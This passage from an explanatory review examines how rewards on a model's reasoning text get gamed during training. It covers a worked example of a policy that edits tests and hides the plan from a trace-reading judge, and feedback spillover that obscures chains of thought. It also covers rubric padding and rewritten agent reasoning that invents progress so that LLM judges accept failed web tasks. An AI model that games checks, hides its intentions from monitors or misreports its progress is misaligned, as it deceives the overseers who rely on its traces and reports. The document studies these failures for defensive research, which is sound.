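An outcome reward can also protect soundness if polished but faulty reasoning tends to produce wrong answers. Suppose the policy's chance of a right answer rises one for one with soundness, a right answer receives a reward of 1, and the judge's score has a weight of 0.3, as at the start of SophiaVL-R1's training. Training that raises soundness by 0.1 then increases the expected reward by 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.06 = 0.118, where 0.06 is the rise in the judge's score. The same amount of training on presentation increases it by only 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.06, so improving soundness now raises the reward more.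 This may be one reason why SophiaVL-R1 improved on problems with checkable answers. The protection disappears on questions the policy always gets right, because every response receives the same outcome reward.

### Agreement, independence and conflict

The harm a gamed score causes depends on how the thinking reward relates to the outcome reward. Kaufmann and colleagues name three possible relationships in the title of their 2026 paper, *Aligned, Orthogonal or In-conflict*.

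The rewards agree when the behaviour the judge rewards also helps with the task. On the fraction problem, a judge might reward traces that substitute x = 14 back into the original fraction. Actually checking the answer this way increases both rewards, because it also catches mistakes and so makes a right answer more likely.

The thinking reward and the outcome reward are independent when satisfying the judge doesn't change the outcome reward. Suppose a judge rewards traces that keep to English, and the policy reasons equally well in English and in a mixture of languages. The policy can then get the language reward without losing any outcome reward. It can still game an independent thinking reward, for example by padding its traces with considerations that have no effect on the answer when the judge rewards apparent thoroughness.

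They conflict when the task pays for something that the judge punishes the trace for mentioning. Suppose a programming task pays 1 if the code passes its tests, and the policy is able to edit the tests. An honest attempt succeeds 20% of the time. A judge reads the trace, but not the code, and deducts 0.5 if the trace mentions a plan to edit the tests. The policy's average rewards are then:

| What the policy does | Outcome reward | Judge's deduction | Total |
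|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts the task honestly | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Edits the tests and writes down the plan | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Edits the tests without mentioning it | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Cheating silently receives the highest reward. A larger deduction does not change this, because it lowers the reward only for cheating openly. With a deduction of 0.9, open cheating receives 0.1, less than honest work, but silent cheating still receives 1.

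The theory predicts hiding only in this situation because hiding does not raise the reward in others. A policy that gains reward by checking its work gets no extra reward for concealing the check, and one that gains reward by writing in English has no rewarded misconduct to leave out of the trace. The policy may exaggerate or pad in either case, but the rewards do not favour omitting what it is doing over reporting it.

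A conflict depends on the task as well as the judge. The same penalty would be harmless if the policy could not edit the tests, because it would have no rewarded cheat to mention in its trace. A trainer who does not know about an exploit can therefore create a conflict without realising it. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025), which reports that such a penalty led to hidden cheating, advises developers against strong optimisation pressure on traces, even if avoiding it leaves models somewhat less capable or aligned.

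Hiding can occur even without a thinking reward, because the task can conflict with a penalty on the output. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* describes two ways in which such a penalty can make traces look safe. A model that learns to write safe-looking outputs may generalise the habit to its traces. And because the output depends on the trace, a safe-looking trace can make a safe-looking output more likely, so training reinforces both. A change in the trace caused by rewards applied only to the output is called *feedback spillover*.

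### Text the policy needs and text it tends to write

A trace influences the answer because every token the model writes becomes input for later tokens. On a long calculation, the model needs that input because it can do only a limited amount of computation per token, so it writes down intermediate results and uses them later. On an easier question, it may be able to work out the answer while writing it, in which case the trace is habitual text that it does not need. Researchers can test whether the model needed a trace by deleting or altering it and checking whether the answer changes.

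Outcome training can leave a lot of habitual text in a model's reasoning. Suppose a company trains a model to send customer complaints to the right team, which depends only on a product code in the message. Early traces discuss the customer's tone instead. Some of these responses happen to pick the right team, and training reinforces everything in them, including the remarks about tone. Once the model learns to go straight from the code to the answer, a trace about tone gets the same reward as a trace about the code. When every response in a group is right, the outcome reward stops changing the text. The finished model may keep writing thoughtful remarks about tone that play no part in its decisions.

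Some alignment researchers call this *vestigial reasoning*, by analogy with organs that have lost their function. The trace is unfaithful, but it need not contain a hidden message or result from pressure to deceive. A length penalty would probably remove some of the leftover text, but it could also train the policy to compress its useful reasoning into fewer, less readable words.

A thinking reward can change habitual text without making outcomes worse. If the judge scores traces higher for citing evidence, the complaints model can learn to quote the customer's message at length while the computation that picks the team stays the same. The outcome reward discourages changes only to text the policy needs, because those changes put right answers at risk. This gives a more specific reason to expect presentation to be easy to change.

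In the cheating example, if editing the tests takes several steps that the policy cannot carry out without planning them in the trace, it cannot cheat silently. A deduction above 0.8 then makes honest work the best remaining option, so the judge would reduce the cheating itself. The policy might instead learn to word the plan so that the judge does not detect it, but that is harder to learn than leaving out a sentence it never needed. Hiding should therefore be easier for simple misconduct than for misconduct that the policy needs the trace to carry out.

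### Measuring which reward selected a trait

The leftover remarks about tone spread because they occurred alongside rewarded answers. Soubki and colleagues' experiment with suggested answers was a test of an equation for this process. They show that training follows the Price equation, which evolutionary biologists use to describe how natural selection changes the average level of a characteristic. For any fixed property of the text,

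change in the property's average level = covariance of reinforcement and the property

Reinforcement here means the factor by which an update multiplies a response's probability. Suppose four responses are equally likely and two of them begin with a plan. An update multiplies the probability of those two by 1.2 and of the others by 0.8. The covariance between reinforcement and having a plan is (1.2 + 1.2) ÷ 4 − 1 × 0.5 = 0.1, and the share of responses with a plan rises by that amount, from 0.5 to 0.6. The result is the same whatever the reason the responses with plans did well. Their plans may have helped, or may have appeared alongside something else that did.

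Soubki and colleagues first demonstrated this in a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible responses to each. A hidden quality determined the reward, and they gave some responses a label that was correlated with that quality but had no effect on the reward. The label spread when the correlation was positive and became rarer when it was negative. A property that no response has at the start cannot spread, so a thinking reward can select sound reasoning only if some of the sampled traces are sounder than others.

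In the experiment with suggested answers, the equation's final estimates of how much more the model followed wrong suggestions were within 0.016 of the measured change. The equation holds exactly for any fixed property of the text, so this close fit confirms only that sampled responses give good estimates. The equation also cannot forecast a training run, because calculating the reinforcement requires the model from both before and after the update.

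A property's early correlation with the reward may still indicate whether training will increase or reduce it. Soubki and colleagues tracked 15 features, which are patterns in a model's internal activations, in a two-billion-parameter model trained on grade-school word problems. Features that correlated positively with reward before training generally became stronger, and those that correlated negatively became weaker. Most of the change happened within about five updates, while accuracy continued to improve. A trainer who checks a trait only at the end of a run could therefore miss when and under what conditions it spread.

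When a policy is trained with both an outcome reward and a thinking reward, it is useful to know which one is responsible for a given trait. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* introduces a framework for answering such questions, called Trait Selection Decomposition. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, published the paper on 3 December 2026 with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. The framework quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more common, so that developers can address the source of a bad trait without having to rely on qualitative arguments. Apollo reports having verified the framework in several reinforcement learning pipelines.

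A simplified calculation shows why it helps to separate the pressure from each reward. If training changes each response's probability in proportion to its advantage, the pressure towards a feature is proportional to the feature's covariance with the total reward. That covariance is the weighted sum of the feature's covariances with the outcome reward and the judge's score. Suppose there are four responses, two right and two wrong, and one of each pair begins with a plan. The judge gives 0.9 to traces with a plan and 0.5 to those without. Plans are equally common among right and wrong answers, so their covariance is 0 with the outcome reward and 0.10 with the judge's score, and all the pressure towards plans comes from the judge. If instead both right answers have plans and neither wrong answer does, the covariance with the outcome reward is 0.25. A judge's score with a weight of 0.3 then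 contributes only 0.03, or about a tenth of the total.

A measurement of this kind could help show whether four-step plans became more common in the model trained with Thinking Checklist Reward because they accompanied better answers or because they satisfied the checklist. To find out whether the plans improved the answers, a researcher would also have to remove or replace the plans and see whether the answers changed.

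### Language drift and the case for rewarding the text

If an outcome reward gives the same score to all traces that lead to the same answer, it does not reward traces for being readable. Sullivan and Koller (2026) prove this formally in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*. They define a model's language drift as the Kullback–Leibler divergence from human text to the model's text, averaged over prompts. The drift is zero if the model writes exactly as people do, and it grows without limit as the model becomes less likely to write what people write.

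A model trained only on final answers can provably drift arbitrarily far without losing any reward. The reward depends on the total probability of reaching the right answer, summed over all possible traces, so training can move probability from readable traces to unreadable ones as long as that total does not fall. Training a model to imitate a fixed set of worked examples limits this drift, because a model that drifted too far would no longer match them.

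The theorem establishes only what the reward allows, so it cannot predict what a training run will do. Many trainers also penalise the policy for moving away from a reference copy, and reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the starting model. Sullivan and Koller suggest that drift arises mainly when a task requires behaviour the model does not yet have. They tested this on grade-school word problems with small versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen, training each five times by reinforcement learning and five times by imitation. Three other models then read part of each trace, without the question, and guessed which answer it would reach. For Llama and Gemma, these guesses were less accurate when the trace came from a model trained by reinforcement learning than from one trained by imitation, even when the two solved the problems about equally well. For Qwen there was almost no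 difference. Qwen could already solve many of the problems, and about two-thirds of its improvement came from learning to stop after giving an answer.

The drift also differed between runs. Llama and Gemma models from separate reinforcement learning runs were worse at following one another's traces than models from separate imitation runs. A judge built from the same base model as the policy might therefore still misread the policy's traces.

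These results fit the hypothesis, but they come from three models of at most 1.5 billion parameters and a single dataset. The models used for comparison had learned to imitate tidy human solutions, which may have made their traces easier to follow and so explain some of the gap. The drift was also mild. In one example, a Llama model confused the cost of a dog with the cost of grooming it, which could just as easily be a plain mistake as a change in what its words mean.

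The best case for putting some reward on the reasoning text is to keep it readable to a monitor, which the outcome reward alone does not do. Rewarding readability also seems less likely to encourage hiding than penalising bad intentions is. If readable and unreadable traces work equally well, the policy can earn the readability reward by writing clearly, without losing any outcome reward.

Sullivan and Koller are more pessimistic. They prove that loosening any limit on drift allows a higher expected reward, and conclude that developers may be unable to improve monitorability without harming performance at the frontier. But their measure counts any departure from human text as drift, including the absence of human mistakes. Suppose people answer a certain question correctly 60% of the time. A model that is wrong 1% of the time has a drift of at least 1.2 on that question, and one that is wrong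 0.01% of the time has a drift of at least 3.0, however clearly they write. Sullivan and Koller reply that if a model wrote the same faulty reasoning as people and then gave the right answer, its words must have changed meaning. That reply does not cover correct reasoning that people can follow but would not have found, such as a clear proof of an unsolved theorem, which the measure would still count as drift.

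The evidence that making traces readable reduces performance is empirical. The theorem does not show it, and Sullivan and Koller did not test it. DeepSeek's reward for keeping to one language slightly reduced coding performance. Sullivan and Koller cite Jose (2025), who found that reasoning models sometimes write illegible passages within otherwise valid traces and do considerably worse without them. If the policy needs those passages, a judge that penalises them does conflict with the task. The policy would then have to find a readable way to do the same work, lose some accuracy, or write text that the judge rates as readable while continuing the useful computation in a form the judge does not recognise.

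## Training comparisons: when scoring the trace helped and when it was gamed

Training the same model with and without a thinking reward directly tests whether the reward helps. In such comparisons, SophiaVL-R1 and Thinking Checklist Reward did better with the reward once their designers had limited the judge's influence, but versions that simply added the judge's score did worse than some baselines. Other studies scored the trace by counting surface features, grading individual steps or checking it against a rubric (a list of written criteria). Each method leaves a different easy way to raise the score, and in several cases the policy learned to use it.

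### Counting surface features

The simplest rewards for reasoning text don't use a judge. Kansal and Jha (2026), in *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models*, tried one while training Qwen3 models to answer multiple-choice medical questions. Half of the score was for a trace longer than 20 characters, 30% for words such as "first", "therefore" and "finally", and 20% for numbered lists, with a penalty for repetition. A trace could therefore get full marks with no medical content. They found that this reward made the text more readable at first, but was often unstable and led to reward gaming.

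They also tried a thinking reward called *path alignment*, which measured how many of the terms in the chain of facts leading to the answer appeared in the trace. They knew this chain because they had generated each question from a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts about diseases, drugs and symptoms. The table shows accuracy on 3,675 test questions for an eight-billion-parameter model that was first trained to imitate worked examples and then trained with one of several rewards.

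| Reward | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 70.86 |
| Answers: right 1, wrong 0 | 79.46 |
| Answers: right 0.1, wrong −1 | 79.54 |
| Path alignment only | 79.29 |
| Path alignment, with right 1, wrong 0 | 68.03 |
| Path alignment, with right 0.1, wrong −1 | 82.20 |
| Path alignment, right 1, wrong 0, surface features and similarity to an expert trace | 55.21 |

The results don't show whether the surface-feature reward caused the collapse in the last row. Kansal and Jha give no result for that reward without the other thinking rewards, and path alignment with the ordinary answer reward had already fallen below the imitation baseline. Changing the answer reward from 1 for right and 0 for wrong to 0.1 and −1 then raised accuracy by 14 points. This is hard to explain, because GRPO subtracts the group's mean and the change therefore only widens the gap between right and wrong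 from 1 to 1.1. Unstable training may account for part of these differences. Without the imitation stage, the combination of all four rewards was even the best of those tested on 10,000 examples, at 68.44%.

Kansal and Jha sampled only two responses per question, which probably contributed to the instability. Normalisation gives the higher-scoring response +1 and the other −1, so if both answers were right, one extra "therefore" could create the same reward gap as the difference between a right and a wrong answer.

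In the best run, adding path alignment to the same answer reward raised accuracy by 2.66 points, or about 98 more questions answered correctly. This suggests that a score based on the relevant facts can help where a count of connectives does not. But path alignment only matches words, so a trace that names the right diseases and drugs but connects them wrongly could score as well as one that connects them correctly.

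### Adding up step scores

A process reward model looks at the reasoning itself, but the trainer still has to combine its step scores. Reinforcement learning normally adds up the rewards that follow each action, which here means summing the scores of the remaining steps. If the scores are positive, every extra step pays. Suppose a process reward model gives 0.9 to each sound step in the fraction problem, 0.9 to each restatement of an earlier step and 0.1 to a false step:

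| Trace | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four sound steps | 3.6 | 0.66 | 0.9 |
| Four sound steps and six restatements | 9.0 | 0.35 | 0.9 |
| Four sound steps and one false step | 3.7 | 0.07 | 0.1 |

If the reward is the sum of the step scores, padding more than doubles it, and even adding a false step raises it slightly. Multiplying the scores, as Lightman and colleagues did to rank solutions, penalizes the false step but also favors short solutions over long ones. Using the lowest step score as the reward penalizes the false step without rewarding padding.

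*Stop Summation* (Cheng et al., 2025) introduced PURE, which sets the return for each reasoning step to the lowest score from that step onwards. An error therefore lowers the return for itself and the steps leading up to it, but not for sound steps after it. Cheng and colleagues found that summing the scores made training collapse almost from the start. With the minimum, the policy reached results comparable to training on checked answers in about 30% as many training steps. Adding checked answers for a tenth of the data further reduced gaming and gave their best model, built on Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

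Using the minimum step score removes the reward for padding, but a policy can still gain by writing fewer steps, since each step risks a low score. It could merge a doubtful step into a longer one that looks sound. The minimum also doesn't help if the process reward model overrates every step, which may be why a small share of checked answers was still useful.

### Rubrics tied to steps

Rubrics give the judge more specific criteria than general quality, and four studies built them in different ways. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (*Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, 2026) tied each criterion to a step of the trace, while Jia and colleagues drew criteria from the policy's own successful solutions. Sheng, Ma and colleagues (*Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics*, 2026) trained the policy to write the criteria itself. Sanders, Weir and colleagues (*Generating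 Data-Driven Reasoning Rubrics for Domain-Adaptive Reward Modeling*, 2026) used a list of known errors.

The table gives accuracy in percent. The first three rows are averages over six mathematics benchmarks, five visual reasoning benchmarks, and seven benchmarks in mathematics and science-heavy general knowledge, respectively. The last row covers 340 held-out mathematics problems.

| Study | Policy | Judge | Outcome reward only | Simpler judge score | Full method |
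|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | gpt-oss-20b | 67.26 | 68.96 (one rubric score per response) | 72.53 |
| Jia and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | gpt-oss-20b | 53.75 | 53.11 (no rubric) | 55.26 |
| Sheng and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | Fine-tuned Qwen3-4B | 46.92 | – | 48.25 |
| Sanders and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | Amazon Nova Lite | 16.1 | 10.5 (no rubric) | 15.2 |

Xie and colleagues first measured how often a single score for a whole response misjudges its steps. In 1,000 solutions by the untrained policy, 18.2% of the steps in solutions with right answers were wrong, and 49.9% of the steps in solutions with wrong answers were right. For each of about 16,000 problems, they then had OpenAI's GPT-5 compare right and wrong solutions and write a rubric for scoring steps separately. Most criteria describe a necessary step, such as multiplying two given equations together,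 while others describe a common mistake or an especially neat approach.

During training, the judge decides whether a response meets each criterion and which numbered step the criterion concerns. The algorithm compares each step's score with the scores of the same-numbered step in the other responses, and adds the normalised result to the outcome advantage for that step's tokens only. Two of the researchers checked 664 of the judge's decisions and agreed with 89.3% of them on whether the response met the criterion and 80.7% on which step it concerned. Step 2 of one solution may also serve a different purpose from step 2 of another, so the comparison is rough.

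The step-wise method beat a single rubric score per response at both model sizes tested, by 3.57 points at 8 billion parameters and 2.75 points at 32 billion. Both approaches used the same rubrics and judge, so these gains come from how the method assigns scores to steps. In programming, a single score per response did worse than code tests alone on two of four benchmarks, while step-wise scores did worse on one.

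This way of scoring can also fail. When Xie and colleagues stopped comparing steps across responses, average accuracy fell to 56.76%. Criteria that every response met still reinforced what the policy was already doing, and it learned to put its whole solution under the heading "Step 1", where a single step received all the credit. One such trace was more than 4,000 tokens long and contained repeated checks and restatements.

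Xie and colleagues also report that the single rubric score rewarded visible effort. On the 2025 AIME, responses from the model trained with it contained an average of 25.4 self-correction phrases, against 0.9 for the untrained model and 14.8 for the model trained with step-wise scores. Some responses got stuck, including a geometry solution that made 34 revisions and ran out of space before giving an answer. However, outcome rewards alone can also make such phrases more common, as happened with R1-Zero, and Xie and colleagues do not give the figure for a model trained only on outcomes. By their full definition of looping, which includes repeated headings and paragraphs, the untrained model looped more often (56.8%) than the one trained with the single score (48.1%). The reward seems to have changed the form of the looping, but the comparison does not show that it caused looping.

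They argue that their final method removes the incentive to game the rubric because it normalises the outcome reward and the rubric score separately. The formula does not guarantee this, because it adds the two parts and each has a standard deviation of 1. In a group where half the answers are right, a wrong answer has an outcome advantage of −1. If the judge rates a step in that answer one standard deviation above the mean, the step gains +1, which cancels the −1.

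### Rubrics from the policy's own solutions

Xie and colleagues needed a much stronger model to write their rubrics. In AutoRubric, Jia and colleagues sampled eight solutions to each visual reasoning problem from a lightly trained version of the policy and kept those with correct answers. If more than three remained, another language model extracted the steps they had in common, on the assumption that a step found in most successful solutions is probably necessary. The thinking reward was the fraction of these steps that a new trace contained.

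This assumption is reasonable but can fail. Successful solutions may also share habits that have nothing to do with the answer, and a valid but unusual method would score badly. The procedure produced rubrics for only 67% of the problems. The rest were mostly problems the policy usually got wrong, where extra guidance would be most useful.

Jia and colleagues measured accuracy with and without right answers whose traces reached a different conclusion. Excluding those answers lowered the untrained model's score by 3.80 points. After training on outcomes alone, accuracy improved, but the loss grew to 6.69 points. It was 3.68 when a judge without a rubric scored traces during training, and 2.02 when the judge had a rubric. Among these studies, this is the clearest evidence that rewarding the trace can improve a property of it that outcome training damages. However, a language model checked whether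 traces matched answers, and the training judge never saw the image, so it could reward a trace that followed the expected steps from a misread diagram.

Sheng and colleagues had the policy write its own grading criteria during training. For each question, it wrote eight solutions and, in a separate role, a rubric for judging them. A criterion counted only if some solutions met it and others did not, and if meeting it had a correlation above 0.2 with answering correctly. The policy earned one reward for solutions that met these criteria and another for writing criteria that satisfied both conditions.

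A correlation threshold of 0.2 is low for eight solutions. Suppose four are right and four meet a criterion unrelated to correctness. There is a 24% chance that at least three of the right ones meet it, which gives a correlation of 0.5 or more. Some criteria also reward presentation directly. In one of the paper's examples, a solution could earn three of nine points for "hierarchical structuring (e.g., bullet points)" with explicit counts and justifications.

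Even so, the criteria carried useful information. When Sheng and colleagues removed the outcome reward and trained only on the rubric score, accuracy rose. With random scores between 0 and 1 instead, accuracy did not improve and dropped suddenly around step 200. The correlation test still used the answers to choose the criteria, so the rubric-only result does not show that the policy can judge reasoning without knowing the answers.

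Adding the rubric score to the outcome reward improved the eight-billion-parameter policy on six of seven benchmarks, by 1.3 points on average across all seven. The four-billion-parameter policy gained 0.9 points. The most useful comparison for studying gaming is a run in which the policy got no reward for writing better criteria. Its rubric score kept rising, but the criteria did not become better at predicting right answers, so the policy was learning to satisfy criteria that had stopped getting harder. With that reward, the rubric score fell even though the criteria became more closely linked to right answers.

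### Rubrics made of errors

Sanders and colleagues aimed to replace most of the checked answers with an LLM judge's scores. They collected about 200 wrong solutions from the policy, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet described the errors in them. In an earlier test, error lists made this way had about 250 items. The judge looked up the errors relevant to each new trace and returned 1 if it found none of them in the trace and 0 otherwise.

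On the mathematics problems, this raised accuracy from 5.5% before reinforcement learning to 15.2%, close to the 16.1% that the policy reached with checked answers. With the same judge but no list, accuracy reached 10.5%. In their tests of classifiers, Sanders and colleagues noticed that a model asked whether a trace was correct tended to label it correct if it appeared to have settled on an answer. This weakness may be part of the problem with the unaided judge.

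Scoring a trace by listing its errors gives the policy an incentive to write less, because a trace that says very little contains few errors. Summing step scores creates the opposite incentive. The error-listing method worked best when Sanders and colleagues added a penalty for very short traces. The penalty rules out the simplest form of this strategy, but a policy could still write long traces that avoid claims specific enough to be wrong.

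The result is promising but imprecise. The lead over the unaided judge is 16 of 340 problems, and the gap to checked answers is about three problems. Sanders and colleagues also report the best accuracy reached at any point in training, and they chose that point using the same problems. On a programming benchmark, where running tests during training was impractical, the error list raised the share of usable code changes from 2.5% to 20%, but the policy solved only two of 80 tasks.

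Judges with a rubric did better than the same kind of judge without one in both studies that compared them. In Thinking Checklist Reward, request-specific checklists likewise beat an overall rating. Specific criteria seem to make a judge more useful, probably because they leave less room to reward a general impression. They also give the policy a more exact target for what to write.

### Rewarding the trace only when the answer is right

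A trainer can limit gaming by *gating* the thinking reward, so that a trace earns nothing unless the answer is right. Shu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *SAIL-RL*, did this with a product. Their policy was SAIL-VL2-8B, a vision-language model from ByteDance, and Google's Gemini judged its traces. Gemini gave 0 or 1 for logical coherence, for agreement with the image and known facts, and for whether the answer followed from the trace. The average of the three became the thinking score, and the total was

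reward = 0.9 × (thinking × answer × decision to think) + 0.1 × format

The third factor in the product is 1 if the policy correctly decided whether the question needed extended reasoning. When that decision is correct, the reward excluding the format term is 0.9 for a right answer with a perfect trace, 0.3 for a right answer with a trace that passes one of the three checks, and 0 for a wrong answer with either trace.

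Gating therefore prevents a policy from earning reward for polished reasoning that ends in a wrong answer. If the reasoning and answer scores were instead added with equal weight, such a response could earn up to half the maximum reward. *Posterior-GRPO* (2025) applied gating to programming, rewarding the reasoning only when the code succeeded. Its 7-billion-parameter policy did about 4.5% better than policies trained on outcomes alone.

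Shu and colleagues' thinking reward raised accuracy on four visual reasoning benchmarks by 1.6 to 3.2 points over an answer-only reward. The model's trace scores for logic and factual accuracy also kept rising during training, while those of the answer-only model levelled off early. The benchmark gains are better evidence than the rising trace scores, because the model was trained to increase those scores.

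A gate also has drawbacks. A good approach that ends in a slip gets no reward, although crediting such attempts is one of the main reasons to score traces. When every answer to a hard question is wrong, the thinking reward provides no guidance. With a product, a right answer also gets no more reward than a wrong one if its trace fails all three checks. A trainer can avoid this last problem by giving every right answer a basic reward and adding the thinking reward to it.

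More importantly, the gate checks only that the answer is right, not that the trace produced it. If a policy finds the answer 14 in the prompt and then writes flawless algebra, the answer passes the gate and the judge can award full marks. Gemini's check that the answer follows from the trace does not catch this, because the answer does follow from the algebra. Text the policy writes out of habit can be rewarded in the same way. When all the answers to a question are right, the gate has no effect and only the judge's scores separate the responses, as in any tied group.

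### Stronger judges and harder-to-detect gaming

A natural response to gaming is to use a better judge. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (March 2026) tested this by training policies against judges that reason before scoring and judges that score directly. The judges scored the policies' outputs, not their traces, so the paper did not test rewarding the reasoning text. It is still relevant because it shows how a stronger judge affects gaming when a policy keeps optimising against it and there is no known right answer to constrain the policy.

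The experiment used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as a gold standard, both to label the preferences that trained the smaller judges and to evaluate the finished policies. Policies trained against non-reasoning judges readily learned to game them. Policies trained against reasoning judges did well with the gold standard by learning to write adversarial outputs. These outputs also deceived other LLM judges, including on Arena-Hard, a popular benchmark in which a language model compares answers.

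The stronger judges led to a form of gaming that the gold standard could not detect. This weakens a common check on thinking rewards, which is to have a second language model confirm that the trained policy has improved. For Thinking Checklist Reward, agreement between GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro does not rule out that the policy learned to write text that appeals to language models in general.

The choice of judge matters less when answers can be checked. Xie and colleagues repeated their training with two other judges. The average score was 72.53% with the original judge, 70.86% with one replacement, and 71.00% with the other, which had only four billion parameters. All three scores were above the 68.96% for a single rubric score, but the runs lasted only 200 steps, which may be too few for a policy to learn to exploit a weak judge's errors.

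### Small models, short runs and missing failures

The policies in the rubric studies had between 4 billion and 32 billion parameters. Xie and colleagues trained for 200 steps and Sheng and colleagues for 1,500, while R1-Zero was trained for 10,400. A longer run would give gaming more time to develop, and a more capable policy may find ways to game a judge that a small one would not. But larger policies might also need less help from a judge. The results so far do not show which effect is stronger.

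Most of these studies compared a thinking reward with a plain reward for right answers, but a trainer could also improve the outcome reward. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) did this for factual questions by giving 1 for a right answer, 0 for admitting uncertainty and −1 for a wrong answer. With this reward, an eight-billion-parameter Llama model with access to retrieved documents gave false answers 18.8% of the time on average, compared with 47.7% under a reward that treated uncertainty as an error. Accuracy also fell, from 52.2% to 44.4%, so the change suits uses in which a false answer is worse than none. This method doesn't require scoring the trace, so a thinking reward meant to reduce unsupported claims should have to outperform it.

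Language models also produced most of the evidence about the traces. Xie and colleagues report that their final policy gave 14 correct answers on the 2025 AIME, all reached through entirely correct steps, compared with 10 of 12 for the policy trained with a single rubric score. They call this faithful reasoning, but they measured whether the steps were sound, not whether they showed how the model reached its answer. A language model also graded the steps, and the test had only 30 problems.

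The published gains probably overstate how often scoring the trace helps, because most of these papers introduce the reward they test, and researchers have little reason to publish a method that failed. The published failures are mainly discarded variants, such as Kansal and Jha's surface features and Xie and colleagues' one-step traces. Teams that tried a thinking reward, saw it gamed and went back to outcome rewards may never have written it up.

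## Tests on edited traces: what makes a judge raise its score

A trainer can test whether a judge rewards the wrong features without training anything. The trainer rewrites the reasoning text of a finished run, leaves everything the model did unchanged, and has the judge score the run again. Any change in the score then comes from the rewritten text or from random variation in the judge's answers.

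### Rewriting the reasoning and nothing else

*Gaming the Judge* (2026) applied this method to web agents, models that operate a browser to complete tasks such as booking a hotel or finding a product. Each step of a run consists of a screenshot, the agent's reasoning and an action such as a click. The judge reads the user's request and the whole run, then returns "success" or "failure". Whether the agent completed the task depends on its actions and the resulting pages, so rewriting the reasoning should not change the verdict. If it does, a reward based on that verdict is partly a thinking reward, even if the trainer didn't intend it to be.

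The experiment used 800 runs on 659 tasks. Of these, 300 came from AgentRewardBench, an existing set of labelled agent runs, and the researchers recorded the other 500 with Qwen and Llama agents. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 then rewrote the agents' reasoning. At each step, the rewrite could use only what the agent had seen so far and had to end with the action the agent actually took. Nine vision-language models served as judges.

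The *false positive rate* is the share of failed runs that a judge accepts as successes. The *flip rate* is the share of correctly rejected runs that the judge accepts after the reasoning is rewritten. Of every 100 failed runs, OpenAI's GPT-4o accepted about 29 with the original reasoning. After a rewrite that added invented progress, it accepted about 30 of the other 71, a flip rate of 42%. It also rejected about two runs it had first accepted, so its false positive rate rose to about 57%.

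The paper's abstract reports that rewriting can raise false positive rates "by up to 90%", which is a relative increase. GPT-4o's rate rose from 29.2% to 56.5%, a relative rise of 94%, but it still rejected over 40% of the failed runs. Relative figures can also make a robust judge look weak. The rate for o4-mini, another OpenAI model, rose by 117%, but only from 6.4% to about 14%.

### Confident wording and invented progress

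Two kinds of rewrite changed only the style of the reasoning. One made it sound confident, and the other made it sound slow and careful. The rewriting model was told not to add any claims. Style edits such as a confident tone raised false positives by 5 to 10 points, but making the reasoning sound slow and careful had a relatively small effect.

Rewrites that changed the content were more effective. Some attributed the agent's detours to invented problems with the website, and others reinterpreted the task so that whatever the agent had done seemed to fulfil it. The most effective kind described progress that had not happened. It raised false positives by 20 to 30 points for GPT-4o and GLM-4.1V, an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, but by only about 7.5 points for o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.

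A judge's accuracy on unedited runs did not predict these differences well. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 had nearly the same F1 score on those runs (0.850 and 0.855). F1 combines the share of real successes that a judge accepts with the share of its acceptances that are correct. The false positive rate on the same runs was a better predictor in this case, at 29% for GPT-4o and 16% for Claude Sonnet 4.

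Poor reading of screenshots explains only part of the problem. When the researchers replaced the screenshots with text captions, invented progress still raised GPT-4o's false positive rate by 17.5 points.

If GPT-4o's verdict were the training reward, with 1 for "success" and 0 for "failure", a failed attempt would earn 0.29 on average with its original reasoning and 0.57 with invented progress. GPT-4o accepted 92% of real successes, so an agent that describes its failures plainly would gain 0.62 on average by completing the task instead of failing. An agent that invents progress would gain only 0.35, so the false claims would remove almost half of the incentive to do the work.

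A pilot on 50 web tasks compared two GPT-5-mini agents that wrote their own reasoning and differed only in their instructions. One was told to report problems plainly, and the other to write confidently and treat any problem as minor. They completed almost the same share of tasks, but GLM-4.1V overestimated the confident agent's success rate by 19.6 points and GPT-4o overestimated it by 22.9. The wording probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because GPT-4o also accepted many failed runs with unedited reasoning in the main experiment. The instructions could also have changed what the agents did, so the main experiment held the actions fixed.

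The main results depend on knowing which runs failed. GPT-5 labelled the 500 new runs, and its labels matched a single human annotator's on all 50 tasks checked. Other models' scores on the same check imply that only two or four of the 50 were successes, so the check supports GPT-5's failure labels better than its success labels.

### The wrong date in Beppu

In one of the paper's examples, a user wants a hot spring package in Beppu, Japan, from 30 March to 2 April 2025, with breakfast and dinner. The agent clicks 31 March as the check-in date, although it writes in its reasoning at that step that it needs to select 30 March. The judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, identifies the wrong date and returns "failure".

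In the rewritten reasoning, the agent says that it has selected 30 March and that the site has confirmed it. When the agent later clicks 1 April while correcting the check-out date, it claims in the rewritten text that both dates are now right. The agent then filters by meals, opens the cheapest option and picks a room, as in the original run. Gemini now returns "success" and credits the agent with finding a package for the requested stay.

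Both versions of the reasoning mention 30 March, but the rewrite presents an intention as a completed action. The judge's input still included the click on 31 March, so comparing the claim with the action would have revealed the error.

A judge can also change its verdict when the rewritten reasoning makes no false claim about the page. In another example, an agent looks for cruises through the Suez Canal, finds none on a cruise company's site and stops. The rewrite presents this as a systematic search, and Gemini accepts the absence of results as a valid outcome, although the task was to list the cruises' durations. In a third example, the user asks for the highest price paid for a high-rise apartment in a San Francisco neighbourhood in 2021. The agent finds a $1.08 billion sale, recognises that the property is an office complex, and asks whether to continue searching. Claude Sonnet 4 accepts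 this as a success after a rewrite that only makes the reasoning more confident.

### Defences and what they cost

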